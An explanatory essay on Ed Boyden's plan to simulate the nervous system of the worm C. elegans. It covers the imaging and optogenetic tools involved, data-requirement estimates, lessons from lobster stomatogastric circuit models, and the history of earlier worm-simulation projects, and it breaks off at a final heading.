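# Ed Boyden on simulating a brain, starting with the worm C. elegans

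## Boyden, his tools and the worm

Ed Boyden is a neuroscientist and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he leads a laboratory that invents tools for observing, controlling and mapping brains. In 2005, he, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues reported a way to control neurons with light, according to the note introducing *Interview with Edward S. Boyden* (2013). That work helped found optogenetics, for which Boyden shared the 2013 Brain Prize with five other scientists. In 2015, with Fei Chen and Paul Tillberg, he introduced expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue until an ordinary microscope can resolve its fine structure. He has also argued for years that scientists could simulate a brain in a computer if they had a full map of its parts and recordings of its activity. He thinks they should try first with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302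 neurons.

Descriptions of his group's aims differ on whether simulation is an ultimate goal. The Foresight Institute's profile page, *Ed Boyden*, says "one ultimate goal" of the group is to build biologically accurate simulations of entire brains, starting with those of worms and fish and eventually working towards the human brain. The laboratory, which calls itself the Synthetic Neurobiology Group, names understanding as the ultimate goal on its own website, with simulation as a "key direction" within it. Boyden also has a commercial interest in the tools. In *Shedding Light on How the Brain Works Using Optogenetics*, an article for young readers, Boyden (2026) declares numerous patents and three companies he co-founded to seek medical uses for some of these technologies.

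### What he means by simulation

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) follow a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in sharply distinguishing emulation from simulation. In their terms, a simulation only has to give the right outputs for given inputs, while an emulation has to reach those outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.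 They also use "whole brain" only for models that include at least 90% of the neurons, which in the worm means 272 of 302.

Boyden usually says "simulation" for something closer to what they call emulation, a model assembled from measured molecules, wiring and signals that behaves like the brain because its parts behave like the brain's parts. Readers who know the emulation literature may therefore think he is claiming less than he is. He did use "emulating" in the title of a 2022 MIT talk, *Mapping, analyzing, and emulating brain computations*.

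The goal of simulating a nervous system is also ambiguous. It may be to predict the system's activity, to copy one individual, or to understand how the system works, and achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

Prediction is the easiest of these goals to achieve without the others. *Tools for Analyzing, Repairing, and Simulating the Brain* (Boyden, 2024) mentions artificial neural networks that learn to forecast activity across a whole nervous system from its past activity alone. Such a network does not need to include synapses or ion channels, and even if it forecasts well, a biologist may not be able to use it to work out what a drug or a missing gene would do.

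Copying an individual requires far more, because the modeller would need that animal's own wiring, molecules and responses. Researchers can hardly get all of these from a single worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one worm's activity can be recorded in sessions of 5 to 15 minutes over several days, a few hours in total, without severely harming it. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a 2025 essay in The Transmitter, Boyden and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording propose running several kinds of experiment on the same animal and gathering such data from many animals. A model built that way would describe a typical worm rather than copy a particular one.

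Boyden says he wants to understand the brain, but he has conceded that a simulation might not provide that understanding. In *How the Brain Is Computing the Mind* (2016), a text for the website Edge, he wrote that the brain might be an "enormous bag of tricks", which a computer could reproduce by brute force even though nobody could extract a simpler account of it. He thought this outcome less likely, because people can predict one another's behaviour and have language, shapes and pleasures in common. This seems a weak reason, since orderly behaviour does not show that the machinery behind it has a short description.

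When Boyden talks about simulating a brain, he usually means building a mechanistic model of a species' nervous system in order to understand it, and testing the model by its predictions. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), which has Boyden as last author, proposes judging a model above all by whether it predicts the effects of interventions kept out of its training data.

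### The worm

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and 50 micrometres across, and lives for roughly two weeks at 20 °C. The adult hermaphrodite is usually said to have 302 neurons, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. About half of them are in the head. Males have about 80 more. The worm feeds, mates, flees, follows gradients of salt and temperature, learns which odours go with food, and enters states that resemble sleep, so a simulation of it would have real behaviour to reproduce. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a study of worm models on a specialised chip, calls the worm a "standard substrate for linking neural structure to behavior".

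The worm's small number of neurons matters most for experiments on the living animal. A researcher who stimulates each neuron in turn while watching all the others must run 302 experiments, not counting repeats, and characterise 90,902 directed pairs of neurons. For a larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, the same design would need 100,000 experiments and cover some ten billion pairs. A laboratory can't divide this work among many microscopes, as it can with dead tissue, because, as Boyden and Kording point out in The Transmitter, nobody can split a living brain into parts and scan them in parallel. The worm's small size also helps with imaging dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an image of an entire worm at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 4 to 12 terabytes in a single colour, compared with about an exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain.

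The worm was also the first animal with a complete wiring diagram, or connectome. John White and colleagues published it in 1986 after fifteen years of work, tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens across printed electron micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron signals to another by releasing a transmitter, along with 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from cell to cell. A modeller can use the diagram to determine which simulated neurons can act on which through these contacts, which rules out many possibilities before any fitting begins. The diagram does not show how strong a synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. It also combines sections from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, rather than mapping a single worm. Later teams have reconstructed the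 brain or its main neuropil (the region dense with connections) in about ten separate individuals.

The worm's transparent body makes optical methods practical. Experimenters can control neurons with light, and collect the light that neurons give off, through the skin of an intact animal. In a mouse, tissue scatters and absorbs much of that light, and reaching deep cells may require an implanted optical fibre. Recording from a crawling worm is still difficult, because its body constantly changes shape and software has to keep track of which bright spot is which neuron.

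The neurons of *C. elegans* recur from animal to animal, in much the same positions and with much the same connections, so biologists can name each one and combine its responses from different worms in a single model. To identify the neurons, researchers can use NeuroPAL, a strain of worm whose neurons carry distinctive combinations of fluorescent colours. But some chemical synapses differ even between genetically identical worms, and in The Transmitter Boyden and Kording note that the existing molecular, wiring and activity data are hard to integrate because they come from different animals.

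### How the four techniques work

Calcium imaging is older than Boyden's own inventions. It works because calcium ions enter a neuron when it becomes active. Researchers give the animal a gene that makes its neurons produce a sensor protein, which joins a fluorescent part to a part that binds calcium. The protein brightens when calcium binds to it, and a camera on the microscope records the change. The method works in living animals and covers many neurons at once, and in 2014 Prevedel, Boyden and colleagues applied it to a whole worm. But calcium tracks electrical activity only indirectly and slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the usual range is 1 to 30 images a second, which in many types of neuron is too slow to catch individual spikes, the electrical pulses that last about a millisecond.

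Voltage imaging, which also works on living tissue, records the electrical signal itself. The sensor protein sits in the neuron's outer membrane, and its fluorescence follows the voltage across that membrane. One such sensor, Archon, is a mutated version of a light-sensitive microbial protein. Under red light it glows in the infrared, in proportion to the voltage. Boyden says the microscope must take more than 200 three-dimensional images a second, sharp enough to tell neighbouring cells apart and sensitive enough to show a single spike. Voltage sensors also give weaker signals than calcium sensors. One reason to use them in the worm anyway is that calcium sensors may blur or miss graded changes in voltage. Biologists think that many of the worm's neurons, including most motor neurons, signal this way and that only a few fire spikes.

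Optogenetics uses light to change what a living neuron does. It relies on light-sensitive proteins from microbes such as algae and archaea, which use them to store solar energy or guide their movements. An experimenter delivers the gene for one of these proteins to chosen neurons, which then make the protein and install it in their membranes. The protein contains a molecule of retinal, a variant of vitamin A, which changes shape when light of the right colour strikes it, activating the protein. Channelrhodopsin-2, from an alga, responds to blue light by opening a pore that lets sodium ions and protons into the neuron, which makes it active. Halorhodopsin responds to green or yellow light by pumping chloride into the neuron, which silences it.

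Silencing a set of neurons tests whether their activity is necessary for a behaviour, and activating them tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology activated a small cluster of cells deep in the brains of male mice, and the mice attacked whatever was next to them, even a rubber glove. A modeller needs this kind of evidence because recordings alone show only that two neurons tend to be active together, and a third neuron might be driving both.

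Expansion microscopy works only on preserved tissue. It addresses a limit of ordinary light microscopes, which cannot separate objects closer together than about 300 nanometres, while a single biomolecule may measure 5. Instead of improving the lens, Boyden's group enlarged the specimen. Boyden describes four steps:

1. A chemical reaction builds a fine mesh of sodium polyacrylate, the absorbent material in baby nappies, all through the tissue, with strands 1 to 2 nanometres apart.
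2. Linker molecules anchor the tissue's own biomolecules to the mesh.
3. Enzymes, heat or detergent soften the tissue so that it will not resist stretching.
4. Water makes the mesh swell, and the anchored molecules move apart evenly.

If the specimen expands twentyfold in each direction, a microscope with a resolution of 300 nanometres can in effect resolve 15 nanometres (300/20). Fluorescent antibodies can then show which receptors and ion channels are at each synapse. Electron microscopy, which produced the 1986 diagram, shows the shapes of cells in fine detail but reveals little about their molecules.

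The same swelling rules out use on a living animal because it separates molecules that must touch to function, and Boyden grants that this limitation may never go away. He therefore wants to record and perturb an animal first and expand its tissue afterwards. The worm is hard to expand because its cuticle, though transparent, keeps many chemicals out. A protocol designed for *C. elegans* achieved 3.5-fold expansion in its standard form and up to twentyfold with repeated rounds, which gave a resolution of about 25 nanometres. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues judge that reliable expansion of the worm remains difficult, which is a problem for a plan that begins with this animal and relies on this method for its molecular map.

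### The public record

Boyden has set out his views on simulation in essays, interviews and talks over a dozen years. The safest to quote are the edited texts: his February 2016 piece for Edge, the 2024 essay on his tools, the 2025 essay with Kording in The Transmitter, and Lamb's *Ed Boyden, the neurotechnologist who hopes ‘to cure all disease’* (2019), a question-and-answer interview in the engineering magazine E&T. Conversations with Tyler's *Ed Boyden on Minding your Brain* (2019) is a spoken conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, but the show publishes its own transcript with the speakers named. Boyden's 2022 talk at MIT also has a transcript.

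For the other sources, a reader has to use the recordings. *Ed Boyden* (Danaylov, 2014), an interview for Singularity Weblog, covers whole brain emulation and mind-uploading by name, but the site offers only audio and video. The wording of a 2018 conversation on the podcast Rationally Speaking needs checking against the audio. The Foresight Institute lists two recorded talks from 2025 on the path to whole brain simulation, one of which, *Technological Path to Whole Brain Simulation*, was given at a conference on 5–7 December. The event page for another Foresight talk, *Towards Accurate Computer Simulations of The Brain*, gives no date.

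Boyden's fullest recent statement is in Core Memory's *The Grand Quest To Simulate Life* (2026), a podcast of more than an hour in which he gives rough dates for models of small brains and human brains. The machine transcript has obvious errors, such as "monarchs" for "monomers" and "sea elegans" for "C. elegans", so quotes should be checked against the audio.

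## How he proposes to turn maps and recordings into a simulation

### Data before theory

Boyden starts from physics. Physicists have a short list of particles and forces and know how they interact, so engineers can predict how a microchip or a bridge will behave before they build it. Boyden calls such knowledge of the parts and their interactions "ground truth". In The Transmitter, he and Kording argue that people saw the potential of semiconductors only after they had this knowledge from quantum mechanics, and that neuroscience has not yet reached its own "microchip moment".

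The brain has many kinds of parts. In his text for Edge, Boyden put the number of genes at 20,000 to 30,000 and argued that anyone who guesses which one matters most for intelligence or Alzheimer's disease will probably be wrong by chance alone. If two genes act together, 20,000 genes form about 200 million possible pairs. Even a correct guess would not reveal which other genes modify the effect. He therefore proposes to build tools first, then collect data, and only then look for a theory. His precedents are Kepler and Newton, who could draw on long records of the planets' movements, and Darwin, who spent years looking at species before he explained them. He contrasts this approach with that of Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who hoped to understand intelligence largely by thinking about it.

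The argument from chance is weaker than it looks, because biologists don't pick their hypotheses at random. They start from inherited diseases, injuries and earlier experiments, which improve the odds considerably. Boyden's better argument is that neuroscientists have known about neurons for some 130 years, yet nobody who ignored the detail below some chosen level has produced a generally accepted theory of how brains compute thoughts or movements. This doesn't prove that the missing detail held them back, since nobody has yet had all of it to work with.

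Boyden expects maps to help researchers form hypotheses that rest on fewer assumptions, but he doesn't equate a map with understanding. If the brain turns out to be a "bag of tricks", the hope of a simpler explanation would fail, but his method for building a simulation could still work.

### The combined experiment

On Core Memory, Boyden described his "dream experiment", which he would do on a worm or a larval fish. Experimenters would first image activity throughout the living animal, following as many molecular signals as they can, then perturb its cells with light and record what happens. They would then preserve the same animal, expand it and map its molecules. A model would draw on all three data sets. Each animal can give many recordings but only one map, which shows its molecules as they were at death.

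Boyden wants to map molecules as well as wiring because, as he said on Conversations with Tyler, you can't tell from the shapes of cells alone whether a connection is fast or slow, strong or weak. Kording and colleagues point out that an electron microscope image of a synapse may be compatible with many responses, or with no response, since some synapses are silent.

Mapping the wiring and the molecules used to require different microscopes. Boyden now hopes to get both from the same expanded tissue, and he cites work from Austria as evidence that this is possible. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used expansion to trace neurons and their synapses with a light microscope. Google Research, the team's American partner, calls it the first light-microscope method to map all the neurons and connections in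 a block of mouse brain in *A new light on neural connections*. A block of mouse brain is much easier to expand than a whole worm inside its cuticle, so the result is better evidence for the method than for the choice of animal. Andrew Payne, a former student of Boyden's, runs a non-profit, E11, that is adding molecular barcodes, which label each cell so that its branches are easier to tell from its neighbours'.

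The cost of imaging is also falling. Kording and colleagues roughly estimate that a dollar bought about a billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of expanded tissue in 2015 and about 100 billion in 2024. Recordings of living brains are improving much more slowly. The number of neurons in electrical recordings doubles about every seven years.

Boyden compares brains to laptops to explain why he needs recordings of activity as well as a map. Millions of MacBooks have more or less the same wiring, but at any moment they are doing different things. In principle, he says, one could start from a static map and calculate what happens next, because chemists know how free molecules diffuse, and programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might help to model those that touch. The laptop comparison supports only part of his case. A map doesn't show what a machine is doing now,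 but an engineer who knew every transistor could still work out how the machine operates. Nobody knows a neuron's parts that well, so the recordings in Boyden's experiment must also supply the strengths and speeds that no one can yet infer from a map.

### Two routes to a model

Boyden and Kording describe two ways to build the model in The Transmitter. One works upwards from molecules. The modeller takes the position of each ion channel from the expanded tissue, adds a description of how that channel opens and closes, and calculates the neuron's electrical behaviour with cable equations, which treat each branch of a neuron as a leaky electrical cable. A standard form is:

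C ∂V/∂t = (d/4R) ∂²V/∂x² − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane at time t and distance x along the branch. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge per unit area, d is the branch's diameter, and R is the resistivity of the fluid inside it. For each type of channel k, gₖ is the conductance per unit area and Eₖ is the voltage at which its current reverses. The first term on the right is the current that spreads along the branch, and the sum is the current that crosses the membrane through the channels.

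An expanded specimen could show the diameter and the number of channels at each point, but not how gₖ changes with voltage and time. Boyden and Kording suggest that modellers could calculate this from the structure and interactions of the proteins, or that experimenters could determine it by perturbing single proteins with light and watching several signals at once. The experiments could use the worm's own cells or other cells engineered to make the protein.

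The other route treats each neuron as a box with inputs and an output, so the modeller doesn't need to know about its ion channels. Experimenters stimulate neuron A, record neuron B, and repeat this across the nervous system until they can fit an input-output function for every neuron. They then join the functions into a network, so that the output of one becomes an input to others, much as in an artificial neural network.

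To validate a worm model, Boyden and Kording would stimulate a neuron in the model or delete one of its ion channels, and then do the same to a real worm. The stimulation test works for both a molecular model and a network of fitted functions. But the network has no ion channels to delete, so it can't predict the effect of a deletion unless its training data included worms with that mutation. The molecular model could predict it, but building that model requires far more knowledge that nobody has yet.

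Kording and colleagues want to connect the two routes with an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", a machine-learning system. It would train on detailed molecular images of tissue, each paired with a record of how the same tissue responded to perturbation. Given a new image, it would estimate the conductances and other numbers that a simulator needs, with a range of uncertainty for each. Because it would learn about components that recur everywhere, such as synapses and stretches of membrane, modellers could apply it to circuits that nobody had recorded. They take AlphaFold as their precedent because its success depended on a large, standardised collection of examples.

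### How much data the worm would need

In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Boyden and colleagues worked out what the input-output route would require in *C. elegans*. Boyden is the second of the 28 authors and Kording the last. The group wants a model that, once connected to a simulated body, crawls, feeds, lays eggs, defecates and carries out the fixed movements of mating. They leave out learning because it takes longer than the minutes-long recordings they can make in bulk.

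In their design, narrow fluid channels carry worms to the microscope and line up ten paralysed adults side by side, and the microscope scans all ten about ten times a second. To avoid aiming a laser at single cells, the team would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-sensitive protein. Most worms would then have one, two or three responsive neurons, in varying combinations, and a flash over the whole body would stimulate only those. Worms with none would serve as controls. Afterwards the team would expand some worms and map their wiring and molecules. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one setup could handle about 50,000 worms a year.

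They calculate the total recording time, here called T, with this formula:

T = c² × K × Δt₀

- Δt₀ is the time it takes to characterise a neuron that has a single input. They assume 10 seconds, enough for about 100 observations.
- K is the number of parameters that describe how a neuron responds to all its inputs.
- c is the condition number, which measures how unevenly the inputs vary. It is close to 1 if they vary independently, and it grows if they tend to rise and fall together.

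K is the least certain of these. If a neuron simply added up its inputs, about 30 parameters would be enough, one for each synapse. Allowing every pair of synapses to interact raises the number to about 1,000, and adding many three-way interactions raises it to 100,000. Haspel and colleagues chose 10,000 and admit that the uncertainty is high. With c at 3, their worst case, T is 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours. (Their paper converts this to 250 days by mistake.) At ten seconds per worm, the work would take 90,000 worms and a little under two years on one setup. If K were 100,000, it would take ten times as long.

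The formula also shows why Boyden insists on perturbing neurons as well as watching them. Suppose two neurons send signals to a third and always fire together. Stimulating them separately will reveal which one drives the third, but watching them won't, however long the recording. In recordings of a few hundred neurons, according to Haspel and colleagues, the strongest patterns of shared activity are typically thousands of times larger than the weakest. If c were 1,000, for illustration, the formula would give a recording time of about 3,200 years. In their simulations, random stimulation lowers c to between 1 and 3. They also simulated networks of 100 neurons, where longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat and perturbations improved them greatly.

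The calculation assumes that a neuron's response is a weighted sum of fixed terms plus random noise. The authors acknowledge that real neurons don't work this way, but they doubt the difference would change the estimate much. The estimate is best read as a sign that the task takes years of work but is not hopeless.

A simpler calculation, also only an illustration, shows why no single worm could supply the data. Stimulating each of the 302 neurons ten times, at one-minute intervals, takes 3,020 minutes, or about 50 hours. There are 45,451 pairs of neurons, so stimulating each pair in the same way takes about 7,600 hours, more than twenty times a worm's two-week life. If researchers can record from each worm for three hours, in line with the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues, they would need 17 worms for the single neurons and about 2,500 for the pairs.

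Researchers therefore have to pool data from different animals, assuming that a neuron with a given name does much the same thing in every worm. Haspel and colleagues report considerable disagreement about how true this is, since the wiring and activity of named neurons vary between worms. They propose to measure this variation, simulate hundreds of worms that differ to the same degree, and check whether the simulated worms vary as much in their behavior as real ones.

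Pooling also conflicts with the dream experiment, in which one animal provides all the data. A worm that spends ten seconds under the microscope, with two or three responsive neurons, can't provide a full input-output map to compare with its molecular map. Researchers would have to relate molecules to responses statistically, across thousands of partial records. The paralysis is another difficulty, because neurons may respond differently in a crawling worm, which feels its body bend. The authors therefore suggest testing the finished model against recordings from freely moving animals.

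### The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters

Boyden thinks scientists have already successfully simulated the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small circuit of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. When Cowen asked him about whole brain emulation on Conversations with Tyler in 2019, he said that Eve Marder of Brandeis University had made simulations of the ganglion that were both biophysically accurate and understandable to humans. Boyden and Kording also cite it in The Transmitter as a success for bottom-up neuroscience.

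Marder's own work also gives a reason for caution about Boyden's plan. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the part of the ganglion that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They then tried every combination of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

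In 4,047,375 of these, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 real animals, which were lobsters rather than crabs. On all 15 measures of timing, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original set, fell within the normal range. These included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, between two of the follower neurons, nearly always had to be weak.

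So a modeller who recorded the lobster's rhythm perfectly and adjusted a model to match it could end up with any of hundreds of thousands of versions. Most would be wrong about the parts, and their predictions could fail when a drug or mutation changed one of those parts. Haspel and colleagues cite this result when they argue that nobody can work out from behaviour or ongoing activity alone how neurons interact.

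Prinz and colleagues call their circuits "semi-realistic" because they left out some cell types and gave the neurons no branches. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Their objection counts against the claim that real lobsters differ as widely as the models do, but Boyden still faces the problem that many different sets of parts can produce the same rhythm. Experimenters have also found similar variation in living tissue. Goaillard et al. (2009) cite measurements in which currents and synaptic strengths differed several-fold between neurons of the same type.

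This variation makes pooling harder. An animal with strong synapses and few channels and another with weak synapses and many channels may both produce a good rhythm, while a model built from their averages may produce a bad one. *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior and different conductance densities*, a later study of the same circuit, warns that models of average behaviour are not enough for studying such differences.

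One reply from Boyden's side is that perturbing circuits can reveal differences between those that look identical when left alone. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, another study of the pyloric circuit, describes how injecting current into a rhythmic network can shift its timing in ways that reveal the strengths of individual connections.

The other reply is to measure molecules and activity in the same animal. Counting the receptors at each synapse would rule out many of the 452,516 circuits before any fitting began. It would also help with pooling, because researchers would no longer need to average the parts of different animals. They could look for a rule relating the number of receptors to the strength of a synapse that might hold in every animal, even though the numbers differ. This is the best reason for the compiler that Kording and colleagues propose.

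They don't claim it would remove all the ambiguity. A protein may be present but not working, and its effect can depend on chemical changes that antibodies miss or that disappear after death. They would accept any set of parameters that correctly predicts the effects of new perturbations, even if it isn't the one true set. That is a reasonable standard for a simulation, but a lower one than Boyden's talk of ground truth suggests.

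Nobody has yet collected the paired data on the scale the compiler needs. Kording and colleagues estimate that it would take measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several kinds of perturbation. Their leading candidate for the first test is the retina, because experimenters can control the light that enters it, record the spikes that leave it and recognise most of its cell types. They also propose a test in *C. elegans*, to see whether adding molecular data to the worm's known wiring diagram improves a model's predictions.

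## What whole-worm recordings and models have shown

### The 2014 recording

In 2014, Boyden's group at MIT and Alipasha Vaziri's group in Vienna recorded calcium signals across most of a worm's body at once. Robert Prevedel built the microscope and Young-Gyu Yoon devised the method for computing three-dimensional images from its data, according to *Illuminating Neuron Activity in 3D*, Neuroscience News' reprint of an MIT press release. The microscope captured the whole volume in a single camera exposure, whereas scanning microscopes record different neurons at different moments.

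An ordinary camera records where light lands but not the direction it came from, so a neuron above or below the plane of focus looks blurred. Prevedel and colleagues placed an array of tiny lenses, 150 micrometres apart, where the microscope forms its image, and recorded the light behind them. Each lens sends light to different pixels in a small patch depending on the angle at which the light arrives. A neuron near the surface and one directly below it therefore leave different patterns on the camera.

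To recover the volume, the team used a calculation called 3D deconvolution. They first worked out, from the physics of the lenses, the pattern that a single glowing point would make on the camera from each position in the volume. A camera image is the sum of these patterns:

y = Hx

Here y is the list of pixel values, x is the brightness at every position in the volume, and each column of H is the pattern from one position. The software searches for the x that best accounts for y, and for the worm it refined its estimate over 15 rounds. This step let the team resolve about 1.4 micrometres sideways and 2.6 in depth. Without it, the finest detail would be 3.75 micrometres, which is the width of one microlens (150 micrometres) divided by the magnification (40). Each exposure took 2 to 30 minutes to reconstruct, so a recording of 1,000 exposures would take one computer at least 33 hours.

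The worm lay in a narrow channel, mildly paralysed by a drug. The microscope imaged a volume of about 350 × 350 × 30 micrometres five times a second, and in one recording the team marked 78 neurons in the head and along the nerve cord. In closer recordings of the brain region, they resolved up to 74 neurons, of which about 30 were clearly active over 200 seconds. Some of the activity matched what biologists already knew. The AVA neurons, which help to switch the worm into reverse, were active together with the motor neurons for backward crawling and out of step with those for forward crawling. The team also recorded larval zebrafish at 20 volumes a second and extracted signals from about 5,000 cells, though they could not fully separate neighbouring cells at that scale.

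"Whole-animal" in the paper's title describes the field of view better than the neurons, since 74 and 30 neurons are only about a quarter and a tenth of the worm's 302. The press release goes further and says the researchers imaged each of the 302 neurons while the worm crawled. They did film unrestrained worms at 50 volumes a second, but they did so to show that motion blur almost vanished at that speed. They said the microscope could in principle record the whole brain of a moving worm, preferably with added tracking.

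The recordings also have the limits of calcium imaging. The sensor was in the cell nucleus, so it could not show signals confined to one branch of a neuron. If a neuron is already quiet, a signal that inhibits it may cause no visible change. In the press release, Boyden said that to understand how information is integrated from sensation to action, "you have to see the entire brain". The 2014 work showed that the microscope worked, but it did not meet that standard because most of the worm's neurons were still unrecorded.

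### Earlier attempts to simulate the worm

Prevedel and colleagues thanked David Dalrymple for "helping catalyze connections". A few years earlier, Dalrymple had started Nemaload, a project at MIT to simulate the worm's nervous system. Others had already tried, and Jeff Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011) lists three projects. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, planned to include every neuron, synapse and sense, but Kaufman could find no paper on the simulation. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project released an initial report in 1998 and apparently nothing more. Around 2004, a group at Hiroshima University produced a simulated worm that backed away when poked on the head. The group didn't know the strengths of the worm's synapses, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find values that gave the right response. Kaufman called this "kind of cheating". The problem, as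 the lobster circuits show, is that a great many sets of values can produce the same correct behaviour.

Dalrymple thought the wiring diagram was not much help, and told Kaufman that a connectome is like a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. Dalrymple planned instead to perturb single neurons thousands of times with light, record the effects on the network, and use a statistical model to choose each next perturbation. This is close to the plan that Haspel, Boyden and colleagues published in 2023. Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years, and gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020, but no such simulation existed by either date.

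OpenWorm, a volunteer project co-founded by Stephen Larson, started from existing data. By 2011 it had a structural model of all 302 neurons, and its members hoped to add the biophysics as they found it. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told Kaufman that this was premature because nobody knew even whether many of the synapses excite or inhibit. He thought a well-studied piece of mammalian tissue, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate. Larson answered that no retina had a connectome or a unique name for each cell, that genetic experiments were much faster in worms, and that building the framework would show which data were missing.

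Hayworth was right about the data. Zanichelli and colleagues write that OpenWorm had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to infer others from different species. But Larson's practical points still hold, and Boyden has not settled the matter. His 2025 essay with Kording puts the worm first, while the leading candidate in the 2026 compiler proposal is the retina.

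Kaufman expected a worm simulation in about ten years. Ten years later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), reported that neither OpenWorm nor Nemaload had produced a working one. Larson had said in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way there, and Dalrymple had left Nemaload in 2012, partly for lack of funding. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk attributes the failures mainly to timing. For decades the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, which can be done for about three neurons at once.

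Dalrymple replied to the 2021 post that a functional model would need both whole-brain imaging and controlled stimulation of single cells, and that no publication had yet combined them. A group at Princeton combined the two within a year or so.

### Moving worms and single-neuron stimulation

Recording improved first. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded neural activity and behaviour together in about 60 freely moving worms, for roughly 1,000 minutes in all. They followed about 150 neurons in the head, twice as many as Prevedel and colleagues had resolved, though at only 1.7 volumes a second. Because they could identify neurons by name, they could describe how each one's activity related to the worm's movements. Some neurons' relation to behaviour changed with the worm's state, so a model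 that gives every neuron one fixed role would be wrong about them.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) directly tested which neurons drive which others in 113 immobilised worms. They bred the worms so that every neuron carried a calcium sensor and a protein that responds to purple light. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, they aimed a brief laser pulse at one neuron and recorded the rest. They used NeuroPAL's colours to identify the neurons.

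The atlas covers 23,427 ordered pairs of neurons, two-thirds of those in the head and about a quarter of those in the whole worm. Of these, 1,314 pairs (6%) passed a strict test for a connection, and 11% of those connections were inhibitory. Most pairs passed neither this test nor a second one for the absence of a connection, so the atlas is far from a complete input-output map. The response of a given pair also often varied from one stimulation to the next.

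Randi and colleagues then tested whether the wiring diagram could have predicted their results. They built a model of the network with connection strengths taken from anatomy and signs estimated from gene expression, stimulated each neuron in it, and compared the responses with the real ones. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average response. Across all pairs of neurons, R² was below zero. When they adjusted the strengths and signs as favourably as possible, without adding connections, agreement improved but was still poor.

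One reason is that neurons also signal by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that can diffuse to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally. Of the 1,314 connections, 53 met the strict test for absence in the mutants. One runs from the neuron M3L to the neuron URYVL. The two have no direct contact, but M3L makes peptides that fit receptors on URYVL. Fifty-three is a lower bound, because many pairs probably signal both through peptides and through the wiring. The anatomy still predicted responses poorly in the mutants, so peptides can't be the whole explanation.

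The measured responses predicted spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Randi and colleagues simulated the network from their measurements alone and compared the simulated correlations between neurons with those in unstimulated worms. The simulation did better than either of two predictions based on anatomy. It did best when they drove only six neurons, but they had picked those six for their fit to the data, which makes the result look better than it is.

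The experiment mostly supports Boyden's plan. It shows that researchers can stimulate and record named neurons across a worm's head, and that a plan based on wiring alone would fail. It also strengthens his case for mapping molecules, because peptides and their receptors don't appear in a wiring diagram. But finding a peptide and its receptor shows only that two cells could communicate, so a molecular map can't replace stimulation experiments. Randi and colleagues also stimulated one neuron at a time, which can't reveal how a neuron responds to several inputs together.

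Other researchers think the wiring is more informative than the poor R² suggests. The preprint *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* calls the mismatch an "apparent discrepancy" and addresses it by fitting a model constrained by the connectome to recordings made with optogenetic stimulation. Another group fitted a model of the whole nervous system to calcium recordings and found that it predicted the activity of neurons left out of the fitting significantly better when the connectome constrained it. So the wiring narrows down the possible models, even if modellers can't infer the neurons' responses directly from it.

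Another objection to any atlas that averages over trials is that a worm can learn within a minute. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that such averages can't explain how neurons change behaviour over seconds to minutes. This matters less for the plan by Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, which leaves out learning, than for anyone hoping to simulate everything a worm does.

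### Models that predict activity or movement

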